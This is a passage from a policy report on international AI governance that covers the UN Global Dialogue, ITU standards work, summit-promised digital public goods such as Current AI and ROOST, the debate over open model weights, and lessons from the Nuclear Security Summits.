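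The law gives companies the firmest reason to follow a standard. European standards bodies are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and approved the first of them in 2026. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the part of the Act it covers. A government could give F.748.44 similar weight by requiring it in public contracts. Neither Stokel-Walker nor Tanner and colleagues name a government that has done so, or a frontier developer that has published results under the standard.

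China has put the most effort into this work. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group and works for the American chipmaker Broadcom, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have planned it". Chinese experts lead both the new group on physical AI and the evaluation initiative. The group on AI agents has more international support, from Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

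Two sets of testing methods could emerge from this, because the Network of national AI institutes writes guidance without China, while Chinese organisations lead much of the ITU's work on the same subject. Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. A developer could then pass one test and fail the other, and a government without its own experts would not know which result to trust. France and South Korea belong to the Network and also support one of the new ITU groups, so they are well placed to compare the two approaches.

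### How the Global Dialogue works

The General Assembly created the Dialogue in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its mandate is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. States did not give it power to make rules or to check what governments and companies do.

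| | AI for Good summit | AI for Good Global Commission | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | ITU, 2017 | ITU and partners, 2026 | General Assembly, 2025 |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, officials and the public | About 44 leaders, agency heads and executives | All UN member states, and other organisations that apply |
| What it produces | Exhibitions, training, standards work | Advocacy and advice | A summary by the co-chairs |

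Two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, co-chaired the first session. They spent about six months consulting governments and other groups, including at a meeting held alongside the New Delhi summit. They then chose four themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- the gap between countries in skills, access and digital infrastructure
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
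- human rights and human oversight

They also received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and equipment) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Over 500 submissions included a request to continue the process after July, according to IT-Online.

The groups' priorities differ because of what each can do and stands to gain. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can train teachers and officials, and they would receive much of any international aid for that training. The UN has 193 members, so unless many governments sent several submissions each, nearly nine in ten submissions came from other groups. A simple count of submissions would therefore have put safety first, but governments decide what the UN does next.

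The two priorities also overlap, because a country needs trained people and computing power to test whether a model is safe in its own languages. Most governments cannot yet do this testing.

### Two days in Geneva

The first session met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Over 3,000 people attended, including more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people.

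UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, asked for data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030, and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons. In the UN transcript of the safety session, a co-chair recalled that Guterres had also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. That last request comes closest to what governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul.

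A government minister and a representative of another group jointly chaired each thematic discussion. In the session on opportunities, the non-government co-chair, a founder of the software company Yellow.ai, said that the world lacked "practical mechanisms" more than principles and asked speakers to describe what had worked. Estonia's president then said that his country had trained teachers before introducing AI to upper secondary pupils, and had OpenAI and Google adapt their systems to discuss problems with pupils instead of simply answering them, according to *AI opportunities and implications*, an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Another small country could copy this arrangement and would learn more from it than from a general statement about education.

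Many of the formal statements were less useful. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three academics on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compared them and found little common ground. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, but Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in their statements. Governments also did not suggest a suitable forum for dealing with AI as a threat to peace and security. Access to the technology was the only theme that recurred throughout.

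### What the co-chairs ask of states

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They identified four areas where views were converging, according to the abstract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could greatly help development, if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, so sustained investment and sharing of technology are "essential".
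- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring existing initiatives closer together.

These amount to three requests of states: invest in countries that lack capacity, protect rights and children, and make national approaches compatible. The abstract gives no funding amount, date or responsible body for any of them, so a government could agree to all three without changing anything.

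Civil society groups had asked for the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of these prohibitions is among the four areas of convergence. The co-chairs could hardly have claimed agreement on them, because states still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the co-chairs wrote in a passage quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University.

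### The one remaining session

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The ambassadors of South Korea, Jihoon Cha, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, Mutryce Agatha Williams, will co-chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. No later session has a mandate yet. Under the clause of the resolution reproduced by the ITU, the Dialogue will "initially" meet in Geneva and New York, which leaves states room to extend it.

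The new co-chairs, Cha and Williams, have a harder job than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who wrote their summary in their own names and needed no government's approval. Cha and Williams must also hold consultations where governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas". Any state can resist a phrase it dislikes, so the next text could be vaguer than the first, though it would carry more weight.

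Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation dates the review to September 2027, after the New York session, though Tanner and colleagues had expected the two to take place together. Oweke (2026) writes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that states could use the review to renew the Dialogue, give it a negotiated outcome, or begin work on a treaty. They could also decide that the Dialogue has not worked and end it.

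### Why developing countries want the UN route

Every state has a seat at the UN, so no host can leave one out. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* (2025), from the news site Tech Policy Press, says the Dialogue puts more than 100 countries on an equal footing after other forums had largely excluded them. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* quotes a count of 118 countries that belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance. The exclusion has since eased because about 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although endorsing a finished text gives a government less influence than helping to set the agenda.

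Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says many of them feel that richer countries wrote the rules on international tax and debt and that those rules have been painful to correct. So they would like to help write the rules on AI before they depend on them.

The UN can also combine rules with funding. Guterres has called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The fund is only a proposal, but it would address the priority that governments ranked first. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants future sessions of the Dialogue held in developing countries, partly because visas and travel costs keep people away from Geneva and New York.

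### Abstract talks and American opposition

Precise agreements are hard to reach in a forum that includes everyone. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the AI for Good summit that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Some participants in the July discussion were encouraged that the Scientific Panel's report had gone beyond capacity-building into safety, but others found the talks in Geneva abstract and saw no clear path forward. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) similarly argues that the breadth that gives the process its legitimacy also makes it difficult to get past the lowest common denominator.

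Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, raised another objection in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, arguing that decisions about digital technology should stay in forums where companies and civil society take part, and not move behind closed doors in New York. The first session only partly supports her criticism. More than 1,000 non-government organisations attended, but the United Nations required them to apply and to send senior representatives. The consultations on "common understandings" will be between governments, so her criticism may apply more to the second session.

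The United States is the most serious obstacle. It did not block consensus on the 2025 resolution, but six months later Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation in New Delhi, rejected global governance of AI outright. For the July session it sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Most leading developers are American, so a UN agreement on testing frontier models would achieve little without American cooperation. Training officials or building data centres in poorer countries depends much less on that cooperation. American opposition therefore does the most damage to safety, which non-government groups cared about most.

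Speakers at a high-level Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 offered more specific ideas about frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The 15-member Council can adopt binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto any proposal. Xinhua reported calls for action but no decision.

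### The UN as coordinator

One response to these difficulties is to ask less of the UN. A speaker in the July discussion said its most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra's conductor, and leave the creation of new frameworks to others. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, had already advised the UN to concentrate on access and capacity-building rather than build a "superstructure" over the growing networks on AI policy and safety.

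Before the first session, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) took a more ambitious view and proposed a single roadmap anchored in the UN, with a sequence of steps and a process for delivering them. The roadmap would give governments something definite to negotiate, but it would also need the kind of agreement that the first session did not produce.

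Coordination suits the present mandate better, and the July session included a high-level segment called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". But coordination is more ambitious than it sounds, because the organisers of the G7, the summit series and the Network do not answer to the UN and can ignore its advice. The UN's own work on AI is also scattered across many agencies, as the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026) notes in its account of the launch of a UN AI Resource Hub.

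A useful first task would be to establish what the forums have already promised. The South Centre recommends reviewing the outcomes of the earlier summits and their implementation before the next summit in Geneva, and linking those outcomes with the UN process. The Dialogue's mandate to share lessons learned is broad enough to include this review, which would not require any state to accept a new rule. The New York session ends seven weeks before the Geneva summit opens. One of the session's co-chairs represents South Korea, where companies and governments made the most detailed promises of the summit series.

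## Digital public goods promised at the summits

Some of the summits' promises were for things anyone could use, such as datasets, software and AI models. The Paris summit launched two organisations to provide them, Current AI and ROOST. The New Delhi summit added the Global AI Impact Commons, a library of AI projects, and the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. It is easier to check whether a tool exists than whether a government has deepened its understanding of AI, so the results of these promises should be clearer than most.

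### What counts as a digital public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is impractical to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting and clean air are examples. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues note in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a United Nations University study that the Asian Development Bank commissioned, that both properties come in degrees. An openly licensed dataset comes close to having both in full, since millions of people can copy it without using it up and the licence allows them to.

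The Digital Public Goods Alliance, founded in 2019, is a UN-backed group of governments, agencies and other organisations. It keeps a registry of products that meet its definition of a digital public good. In 2025 it recognised Wikipedia, the Tor Browser and the social network software Mastodon, according to its *2025 DPG Ecosystem Report* (2026).

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* has nine requirements. A product must be relevant to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, have an approved open licence and a clear owner, comply with privacy and other laws, and follow recognised technical standards. A technically skilled stranger must be able to run it from the documentation. Users must be able to export non-personal data in an open format and replace any closed component without rebuilding the product. The owner must also explain how the design protects personal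 data, deals with illegal content and guards users against harassment.

The Alliance began accepting AI systems in May 2025. Its chief technology officer, Mirón Torres, explained in *AI systems as digital public goods* (2025) that developers must release their training and test data, code, and model, including its weights, on open terms. They must document the model's intended uses, performance and known weaknesses, along with where the data came from and how they processed it. They must also report how they tested for bias, security problems and misuse, and what they did about any harm they identified.

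The rule on training data is the hardest to meet, because many developers who release a model's weights do not release the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, did not require the full training data in its draft definition for AI, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. The Alliance is stricter about training data than about other content. It can recognise a collection of textbooks whose licence forbids commercial use, but not a model trained on them, because training data must be licensed for any use.

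Personal data creates a sharper conflict. Suppose a hospital uses its patients' scans to train a model that reads X-rays. Publishing the scans could violate the patients' privacy, but withholding them would disqualify the model. Stinckwich and colleagues propose giving approved users controlled access to sensitive data, and describing openness by degrees instead of as pass or fail. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, defend the Alliance's strict threshold, arguing that a looser rule would weaken the other requirements, including the one on avoiding harm. They acknowledge that the rule excludes some useful systems, and the Alliance is now reviewing it.

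The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed only three AI systems among its 243 recognised goods in July 2026. Recognition lasts a year, after which the Alliance must reassess the product. Hardly any other summit-related promise is checked so regularly. However, the Alliance reviews only a product's design, not how a government or company uses it locally. Stinckwich and colleagues point out that many of the harms from AI arise during that use.

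### Why everyone waits for someone else to pay

Suppose ten governments would each gain $2 million from a shared speech dataset that costs $5 million to build. Together they would gain $20 million, but no government would spend $5 million by itself to gain $2 million. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $500,000 and come out $1.5 million ahead. A government that refused to pay would come out $2 million ahead if the other nine still funded the dataset. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, and if they all wait, nobody gets the dataset.

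Economists call this free-riding, and it continues after the launch. If storage, corrections and security fixes cost $1 million a year, ten years of upkeep will cost twice as much as building the dataset. Donors can announce a launch at a summit, but they get little attention for funding the eighth year of fixes. In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised to develop and "maintain" open software, data and AI models through "multi-stakeholder cooperation", which does not specify who will pay.

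The Digital Public Goods Alliance reported in July 2026 that AI companies' automated programs for collecting training data had sharply raised hosting costs for open projects, many of them run by volunteers, and that the companies gave nothing back. The projects can block these programs or charge for access, but either makes them less open. Governments also cut development aid sharply in 2025. After the New Delhi summit, the Alliance wrote in *Reflections from AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that public investment in open datasets was necessary to overcome market failures.

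Some public goods get built despite free-riding. If one of the ten governments stood to gain $6 million from the dataset, it would build it alone, and sharing it would cost almost nothing extra. Companies often create open software this way, writing a program because they need it and then giving it away.

### Current AI

Current AI is a non-profit that funds and builds AI for the public interest. It launched in Paris on 11 February 2025. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) and the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* both give its initial funding as US$400 million. The French government was the main state backer, and other funders included Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) counted eight other supporting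 governments, including Germany, Finland, Switzerland, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

Current AI had named backers from the start, unlike the Africa AI Fund announced in Kigali two months later. But it is unclear how much each backer promised or how much of the $400 million they have paid.

The organisation aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026 it still had $400 million in commitments, according to *Open Source AI Gap Map* (Willison, 2026). Steady progress towards the target would have brought in about $710 million by then. It now needs to raise about $49 million a month until February 2030 to reach the target. Fundraising is rarely steady, so one large government contribution could still close much of the gap.

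Spending has been slow too. Current AI awarded its first grants in June 2026, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in countries including Kenya and Lebanon, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That is 0.8% of the money committed, sixteen months after the launch. The grant total excludes Current AI's spending on its own projects, and a new organisation needs time to hire people and choose grantees.

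Current AI has also released two products. One is Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI built it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit, and the design is open for others to build on. The developers demonstrated the device at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*, but it is unclear how many people use it outside such demonstrations.

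The second product, the Gap Map, is a catalogue of open-source AI. Its first version describes 421 products from 228 organisations, including 85 models and 50 datasets, and about 24,400 more items await classification. Funders could use it to see which kinds of tool are missing and avoid paying for duplicates. The Alliance has recognised only three AI systems, compared with the 85 models in the map. This is partly because developers have to apply for recognition, but most open models would probably fail the rule on training data anyway.

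Current AI's approach may conflict with that rule. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, told The Next Web that large technology companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". She said that missionary translations of the Bible into some Indigenous languages become training data before the speakers have agreed. Current AI wants to build systems with these communities and keep their data local. That protects the communities, but a model trained on data that others cannot download does not qualify as a digital public good under the present standard.

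### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) began with more than $27 million to develop free software that helps online platforms deal with abuse. Platforms had been cutting back on this work. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* reports that safety staff have been widely laid off since 2023 and that Meta decided to stop using automated systems that had detected harassment and misinformation.

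ROOST offers two main tools, which platforms can use together or separately. Osprey lets a platform's staff write rules, which it applies to activity as it happens. A rule might flag any new account that sends the same link to a hundred strangers. Coop gives human moderators a console for examining flagged material and deciding what to do with it. Both tools have reached version 1.0, and ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, from June 2026, presents Coop as ready for everyday use.

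ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* names Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. ROOST has also published an account of how the small team at Kyodo uses Coop. This is the clearest evidence that any of the goods promised at the summits are being used.

ROOST started with existing technology, however. Discord developed Osprey and donated it, according to Columbia's Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*, and ROOST built Coop on technology it acquired from Cove. Discord needed a tool like Osprey whether or not anyone else used it, so its own use is weak evidence of ROOST's influence. Adoption by Bluesky and Matrix is better evidence, because they chose software that another company had written.

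Open-sourcing existing software was sensible because it gave ROOST something to offer within months. It also left ROOST to fix, document and secure the code, which is hard to fund because users can benefit without contributing. Platforms still have to install and run the tools themselves, so even small ones need some technical staff.

The list of users does not show whether the tools catch more abuse or make fewer mistakes than the alternatives. In November 2026, ROOST launched independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material. Similar research on platforms before and after they adopted Osprey or Coop would show what ROOST's own tools have achieved.

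### The Global AI Impact Commons

The Commons came out of the New Delhi working group on AI for economic growth and social good. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good* lists poor knowledge-sharing among the barriers the group wanted to overcome. Many AI projects succeed as pilots but never spread, and a government elsewhere facing the same problem may not hear of them.

Each entry in the Commons describes a project that has already delivered measurable benefits. Entries follow a standard format covering the project's results, its partners, and the technology, money and staff it needed. The Commons is mainly a collection of case studies, and the software described in an entry may not be free or openly licensed.

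Singh and colleagues use the entry for Adalat AI to show how this is meant to work. Adalat AI makes software for Indian courts, including tools that transcribe hearings. A court official in an African country with a large backlog could find the entry, compare the results with those of other projects, and check the requirements, which are modest. The entry also suggests a good fit, because India and many African countries share a common law tradition. If the project looked suitable, the official could contact the partners and arrange a pilot. Singh and colleagues say pilots are already under way in Africa.

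A court needs the pilot as well as the entry because transcription software that works in Delhi may mishear local accents, names and languages, and a wrong word in a witness's testimony could affect a verdict. Each court would need to compare a sample of transcripts with the recordings, and decide who corrects the official record and how long to keep the audio. It could then add its results to the entry.

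It is unclear whether the Commons led to any of the African pilots, since Adalat AI and the courts may have arranged them without anyone reading the entry. A court that first found the software in the Commons would be better evidence of a link.

A library that lists only successes can also mislead. Suppose ten courts try a tool and eight abandon it. If the Commons includes only the two successes, officials will overestimate their own chances and won't learn why the other eight gave it up. Singh and colleagues recommend adding projects that failed, caused harm or closed down. They also warn that the Commons needs continuous updating, a permanent institutional home and stable funding. There is no sign that it has since acquired a home or a budget, and no count of its entries is readily available. The AI Safety Commons has the same problem.

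Open software can spread between countries. The Digital Public Goods Alliance traced 18 recognised software products and found 244 deployments in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Nearly 40% of the deployments were still in the pilot or implementation phase, and the Alliance cautions that counting deployments does not measure benefits.

One recognised product, ClimWeb, gives national weather services a public website and a standard way to issue warnings. After four years, it has 34 national platforms in 31 countries. The World Meteorological Organization's regional office for Africa has been taking ClimWeb to national weather services, whereas the Commons depends on officials seeking out a solution. For projects such as Adalat AI to spread as widely, the organisers will probably need people to help each country with installation, training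 and testing.

### Promises and results

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the least concrete of the four promises. Its 25 endorsers support wider access to AI resources, local innovation and more resilient AI systems. The Charter does not seem to have a permanent host or a budget. Governments can endorse the idea of shared computing power without spending anything, then wait for one another to provide it.

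| Promise | Pledge | Money paid | Output | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | $400 million at launch; $2.5 billion over five years | $3.2 million in first grants; amount received from backers unclear | Suno Sutra device; Gap Map of 421 products | Public demonstration of the device; no user numbers found |
| ROOST | More than $27 million | Amounts received and spent unclear | Osprey 1.0 and Coop 1.0 | Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey; Kyodo uses Coop |
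| Global AI Impact Commons | A shared library of proven AI projects; no sum found | None found | Website with standardised entries; no total found | African pilots of Adalat AI, with no known link to the Commons |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Voluntary cooperation on access to AI resources; no sum found | None found | A text with 25 endorsers | None found |

ROOST has the most users relative to its funding, but the comparison is a little unfair to Current AI, which is trying to build things that do not yet exist. The two Paris promises have staff and funders who can keep working between summits. The two New Delhi promises are newer, but they also lack a clear owner.

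The Digital Public Goods Alliance could take on part of that role. In October 2026, it and three partner organisations launched a collection of digital public goods for AI, starting with language datasets, safety tools, a platform for comparing models, and other software. The Alliance plans to work with Current AI and encourages funders to choose projects from the collection. This would help good projects find money, but the collection does not pay for upkeep.

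### Whether to release capable models openly

Nobody is likely to object to an open dataset of spoken Kiswahili. People disagree much more about releasing the weights of capable general-purpose models, because both universities and criminals could then adapt them.

Martin Tisné, who chairs Current AI, told Fortune that the AI market "could go either way". Power could become concentrated in a few companies with closed models, or open models could spread it more widely. A government with its own copy of a model's weights can adapt the model to local languages, keep sensitive data on its own computers, and keep using the model if the developer raises prices or withdraws the service. Customers abroad had no such copies to fall back on when the US government forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026. Researchers can also examine an open model without asking the developer's permission.

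But a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Suppose someone discovers a year after release that a model can help design a dangerous virus. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block such requests or shut the model down. If the weights are public, copies will remain on computers the company cannot reach, and their owners can remove the safeguards. In a foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, two Asian Development Bank officials warn that requiring full openness could increase misuse and go against the principles behind digital public goods.

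Licences offer little protection. The Alliance requires the weights to have an open-source licence, which cannot forbid particular uses, and someone planning an attack would ignore a prohibition anyway.

Whether to delay a release depends on how dangerous the model might be. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth $10 million a month, and three more months of testing would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 5% to 1%. The delay would cost $30 million in lost benefits but reduce the expected damage by $40 million, so it would be worthwhile. For a small translation model, the chance of such a disaster might be one in 10,000 without the extra testing. Testing could then prevent at most $100,000 in expected damage, and the same delay would mean a net loss of almost $30 million.

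Nobody knows these probabilities well for frontier models, and that uncertainty is central to the dispute. Supporters of release can reasonably argue that a single new model adds little risk if a similar one is already public. But small increases add up over many releases, as they do when companies measure risk against their competitors.

A developer could compromise by offering the model through its own servers first and publishing the weights months later if no serious problem appeared. Stinckwich and colleagues found support for this staged release. The developer would see some misuse during the waiting period, but would have to test separately for anything that becomes possible only after users remove the safeguards.

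Releasing a very large model openly also benefits some countries more than others, because most lack the computing power and specialists to run one well. In a survey of 37 people by Stinckwich and colleagues, respondents from places less prepared for AI put relatively more weight on free access, local languages and training. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a free model is of little use to someone without a suitable computer.

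Gimpel and Mirón Torres favour smaller, task-specific models, which are cheaper to run and easier to audit. Most of the tools promised at the summits are of this kind, and people on both sides of the dispute could support publishing them. The problem returns if developers build such a tool on a capable general-purpose model, because the tool would then qualify as a digital public good only if that model's weights and training data were open as well.

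## Comparison with nuclear security summits and the IAEA

The Nuclear Security Summits are the closest precedent for the AI summits. Leaders from about 50 countries met four times between 2010 and 2016, in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again. They made voluntary promises intended to keep terrorists from obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), either of which can fuel a nuclear bomb. Enough time has passed since the last summit to see which results lasted.

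### House gifts and gift baskets

President Obama proposed the first nuclear security summit in April 2009 and set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. At each meeting, leaders agreed on a communiqué much like an AI summit declaration. In *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*, Cann (2012) found the first summit's joint promises hard to track because of caveats such as "as appropriate", a phrase that also appears in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

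Countries could also make their own pledges, known as "house gifts". Twenty-nine countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, made nearly 60 at the first summit, and the United States added 12. For example, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium (HEU), and Canada promised to help pay for removing HEU from Mexico and Vietnam.

At later summits, groups of countries made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", which any participant could join without waiting for the others to agree. In 2014, 35 countries promised to write the IAEA's voluntary security guidance into their national rules. According to *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016), China, India and Jordan joined them later.

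Like the AI summits, the nuclear summits had no secretariat. Their sherpas kept the work going between meetings, and countries reported on their earlier pledges at the next summit. Gary Samore, who managed the process in Obama's first term, told Tobey that its main value was to force action, because leaders wanted to arrive with something to show. But when the sherpas met in Buenos Aires in November 2010, they could not agree on a common format for the reports, so each country could describe its successes and leave out the rest.

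Cann checked the national pledges from the first nuclear security summit, mainly against public sources, and found that countries had completed about 80% of them by February 2012. The only pledge with no visible progress was Kazakhstan's promise to "consider" a training centre.

### What the pledges changed

Shortly before the last summit, the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counted more than 260 national pledges from the first three summits and reported that countries had carried out over three-quarters of them. Tobey counts nearly 300 for the whole series. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, count more than 935, probably because they include many smaller steps from progress reports and leaders' statements.

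The amount of material removed is a better measure than the number of pledges. The UK government reported that the process had supported the removal of almost 3,000 kg of HEU and plutonium from 27 countries. The White House said that countries had removed or diluted enough material for more than 150 weapons. These figures are roughly consistent. The IAEA estimates that one bomb requires 25 kg of HEU or 8 kg of plutonium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, so three tonnes of HEU would be enough for 120 bombs. Any plutonium in the total would raise that number.

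People also often give the summits too much credit for reducing the number of countries with weapons-usable material. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report a fall from more than 50 to 22, but the higher number is a historical peak. Tobey found that 13 countries and Taiwan got rid of their HEU during the summit years, which suggests that there were about 36 holders when the summits began and that many others had given up their material earlier.

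Much of the work was already under way before the first summit opened in April 2010. By the end of 2008, American programmes had helped convert 52 research reactors in 30 countries to fuel unsuitable for bombs, and had removed nearly two tonnes of nuclear material. Some house gifts were also complete before the summit. Britain had ratified a treaty on nuclear terrorism in September 2009, and Chile had shipped out its last highly enriched uranium in March 2010. Reactor conversions slowed during the summit years, from 18 in the previous five-year period to 9 between 2009 and 2014, although more reactors closed and some of the remaining ones were technically difficult to convert.

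Ukraine is the best evidence that the nuclear security summits made a difference. The United States had tried for nearly two decades to remove 234 kg of highly enriched uranium from the country. It then made Ukraine's participation in the summits conditional on action, and the last of the material left in time for the 2012 summit (Pomper 2016, in *Nuclear Materials*). The host of an AI summit could try something similar by inviting only companies that had published the safety framework they promised.

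The evidence on treaties is more mixed. A 2005 amendment to the main convention on protecting nuclear material extended its coverage from international transport to storage and use within countries. Ratifications grew fivefold between 2009 and 2016, which brought the amendment into force. But half of the 18 countries that ratified it in the two years after the Washington summit had not attended. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that the United States had still not ratified it by 2014, despite promising to at two summits.

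Tobey gives a convincing reason why voluntary pledges worked fairly well for nuclear security. A country that guards its uranium better becomes safer even if nobody else acts, and it gives up little by going first. This is not true of arms control or cuts in carbon emissions, where acting alone can put a country at a disadvantage. An AI company can publish test results or protect its model weights without giving up much, so house gifts could work for those promises. They are much less suitable for a promise to pause development, which rivals may not match.

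### After Russia stayed away

Russia boycotted the last summit, in 2016, although it had more nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material than any other country. It accused the organisers of suppressing disagreement and interfering in the IAEA's work, and said the agenda was exhausted. Relations with Washington had already collapsed over Crimea, eastern Ukraine and Syria. Tobey adds that the summits had depended heavily on Obama's personal popularity, which did not help with Russia once he and Putin were on bad terms.

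Sethi (2020), in *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, attributes much of the nuclear summits' success to agreement between the United States and Russia on the threat of nuclear terrorism. That agreement lasted until about 2015. Its end, like the American refusal to sign the Paris statement on AI, followed a change in one major power's politics and left the other countries with a process that no longer covered the country they most needed.

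The nuclear security summits had better arrangements for continuing their work after they ended than the AI summits have for a year without a summit. In 2016, leaders approved action plans for the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships. The plans contained 137 commitments by Tobey's count, though Pomper called them vague and thought they required very little. Forty countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, open to countries that had not attended the summits. Its founding text, in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2016), gives it the task of "promoting and assessing implementation" of earlier pledges. The AI follow-on meetings named in Paris had no such task.

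Even so, attention faded. Laura Holgate, the chief American sherpa, wrote in the volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. She had hoped that countries would bring pledges to the IAEA's ministerial meetings as they had to the summits, but this mostly did not happen. The IAEA still holds nuclear security conferences, most recently in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*.

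NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median nuclear security score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in its 2023 index, the first decline since the index began. NTI (2025) described American budgets for international cooperation as "in a nosedive".

The organisers invited only 53 countries in all to keep the meetings manageable, and this also caused trouble. *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018) found that when participants later took three of their main gift baskets to the IAEA so that others could join, only one attracted any country from outside the summits. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now the head of the IAEA, complained that "in Vienna we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit" without an excluded country objecting.

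Holgate estimated that only about ten more countries would have come if the nuclear security summits had been open to all, so excluding countries may have caused resentment for little gain. But she blamed the disappointing 2016 ministerial mostly on old arguments between countries that had attended the summits. The Oxford plan for a small core group on frontier AI would risk the same resentment, which its supporters could reduce by letting any country join the resulting pledges from the start.

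The treaty amendment has lasted better than the pledges because it binds its members whether or not leaders meet, though it sets no specific standard for how secure nuclear material must be. The convention also requires members to tell the IAEA about the laws they have passed to carry it out, but only a small share had done so by 2018.

### The bargain behind the IAEA

The IAEA was founded in 1957 to offer states help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for accepting safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

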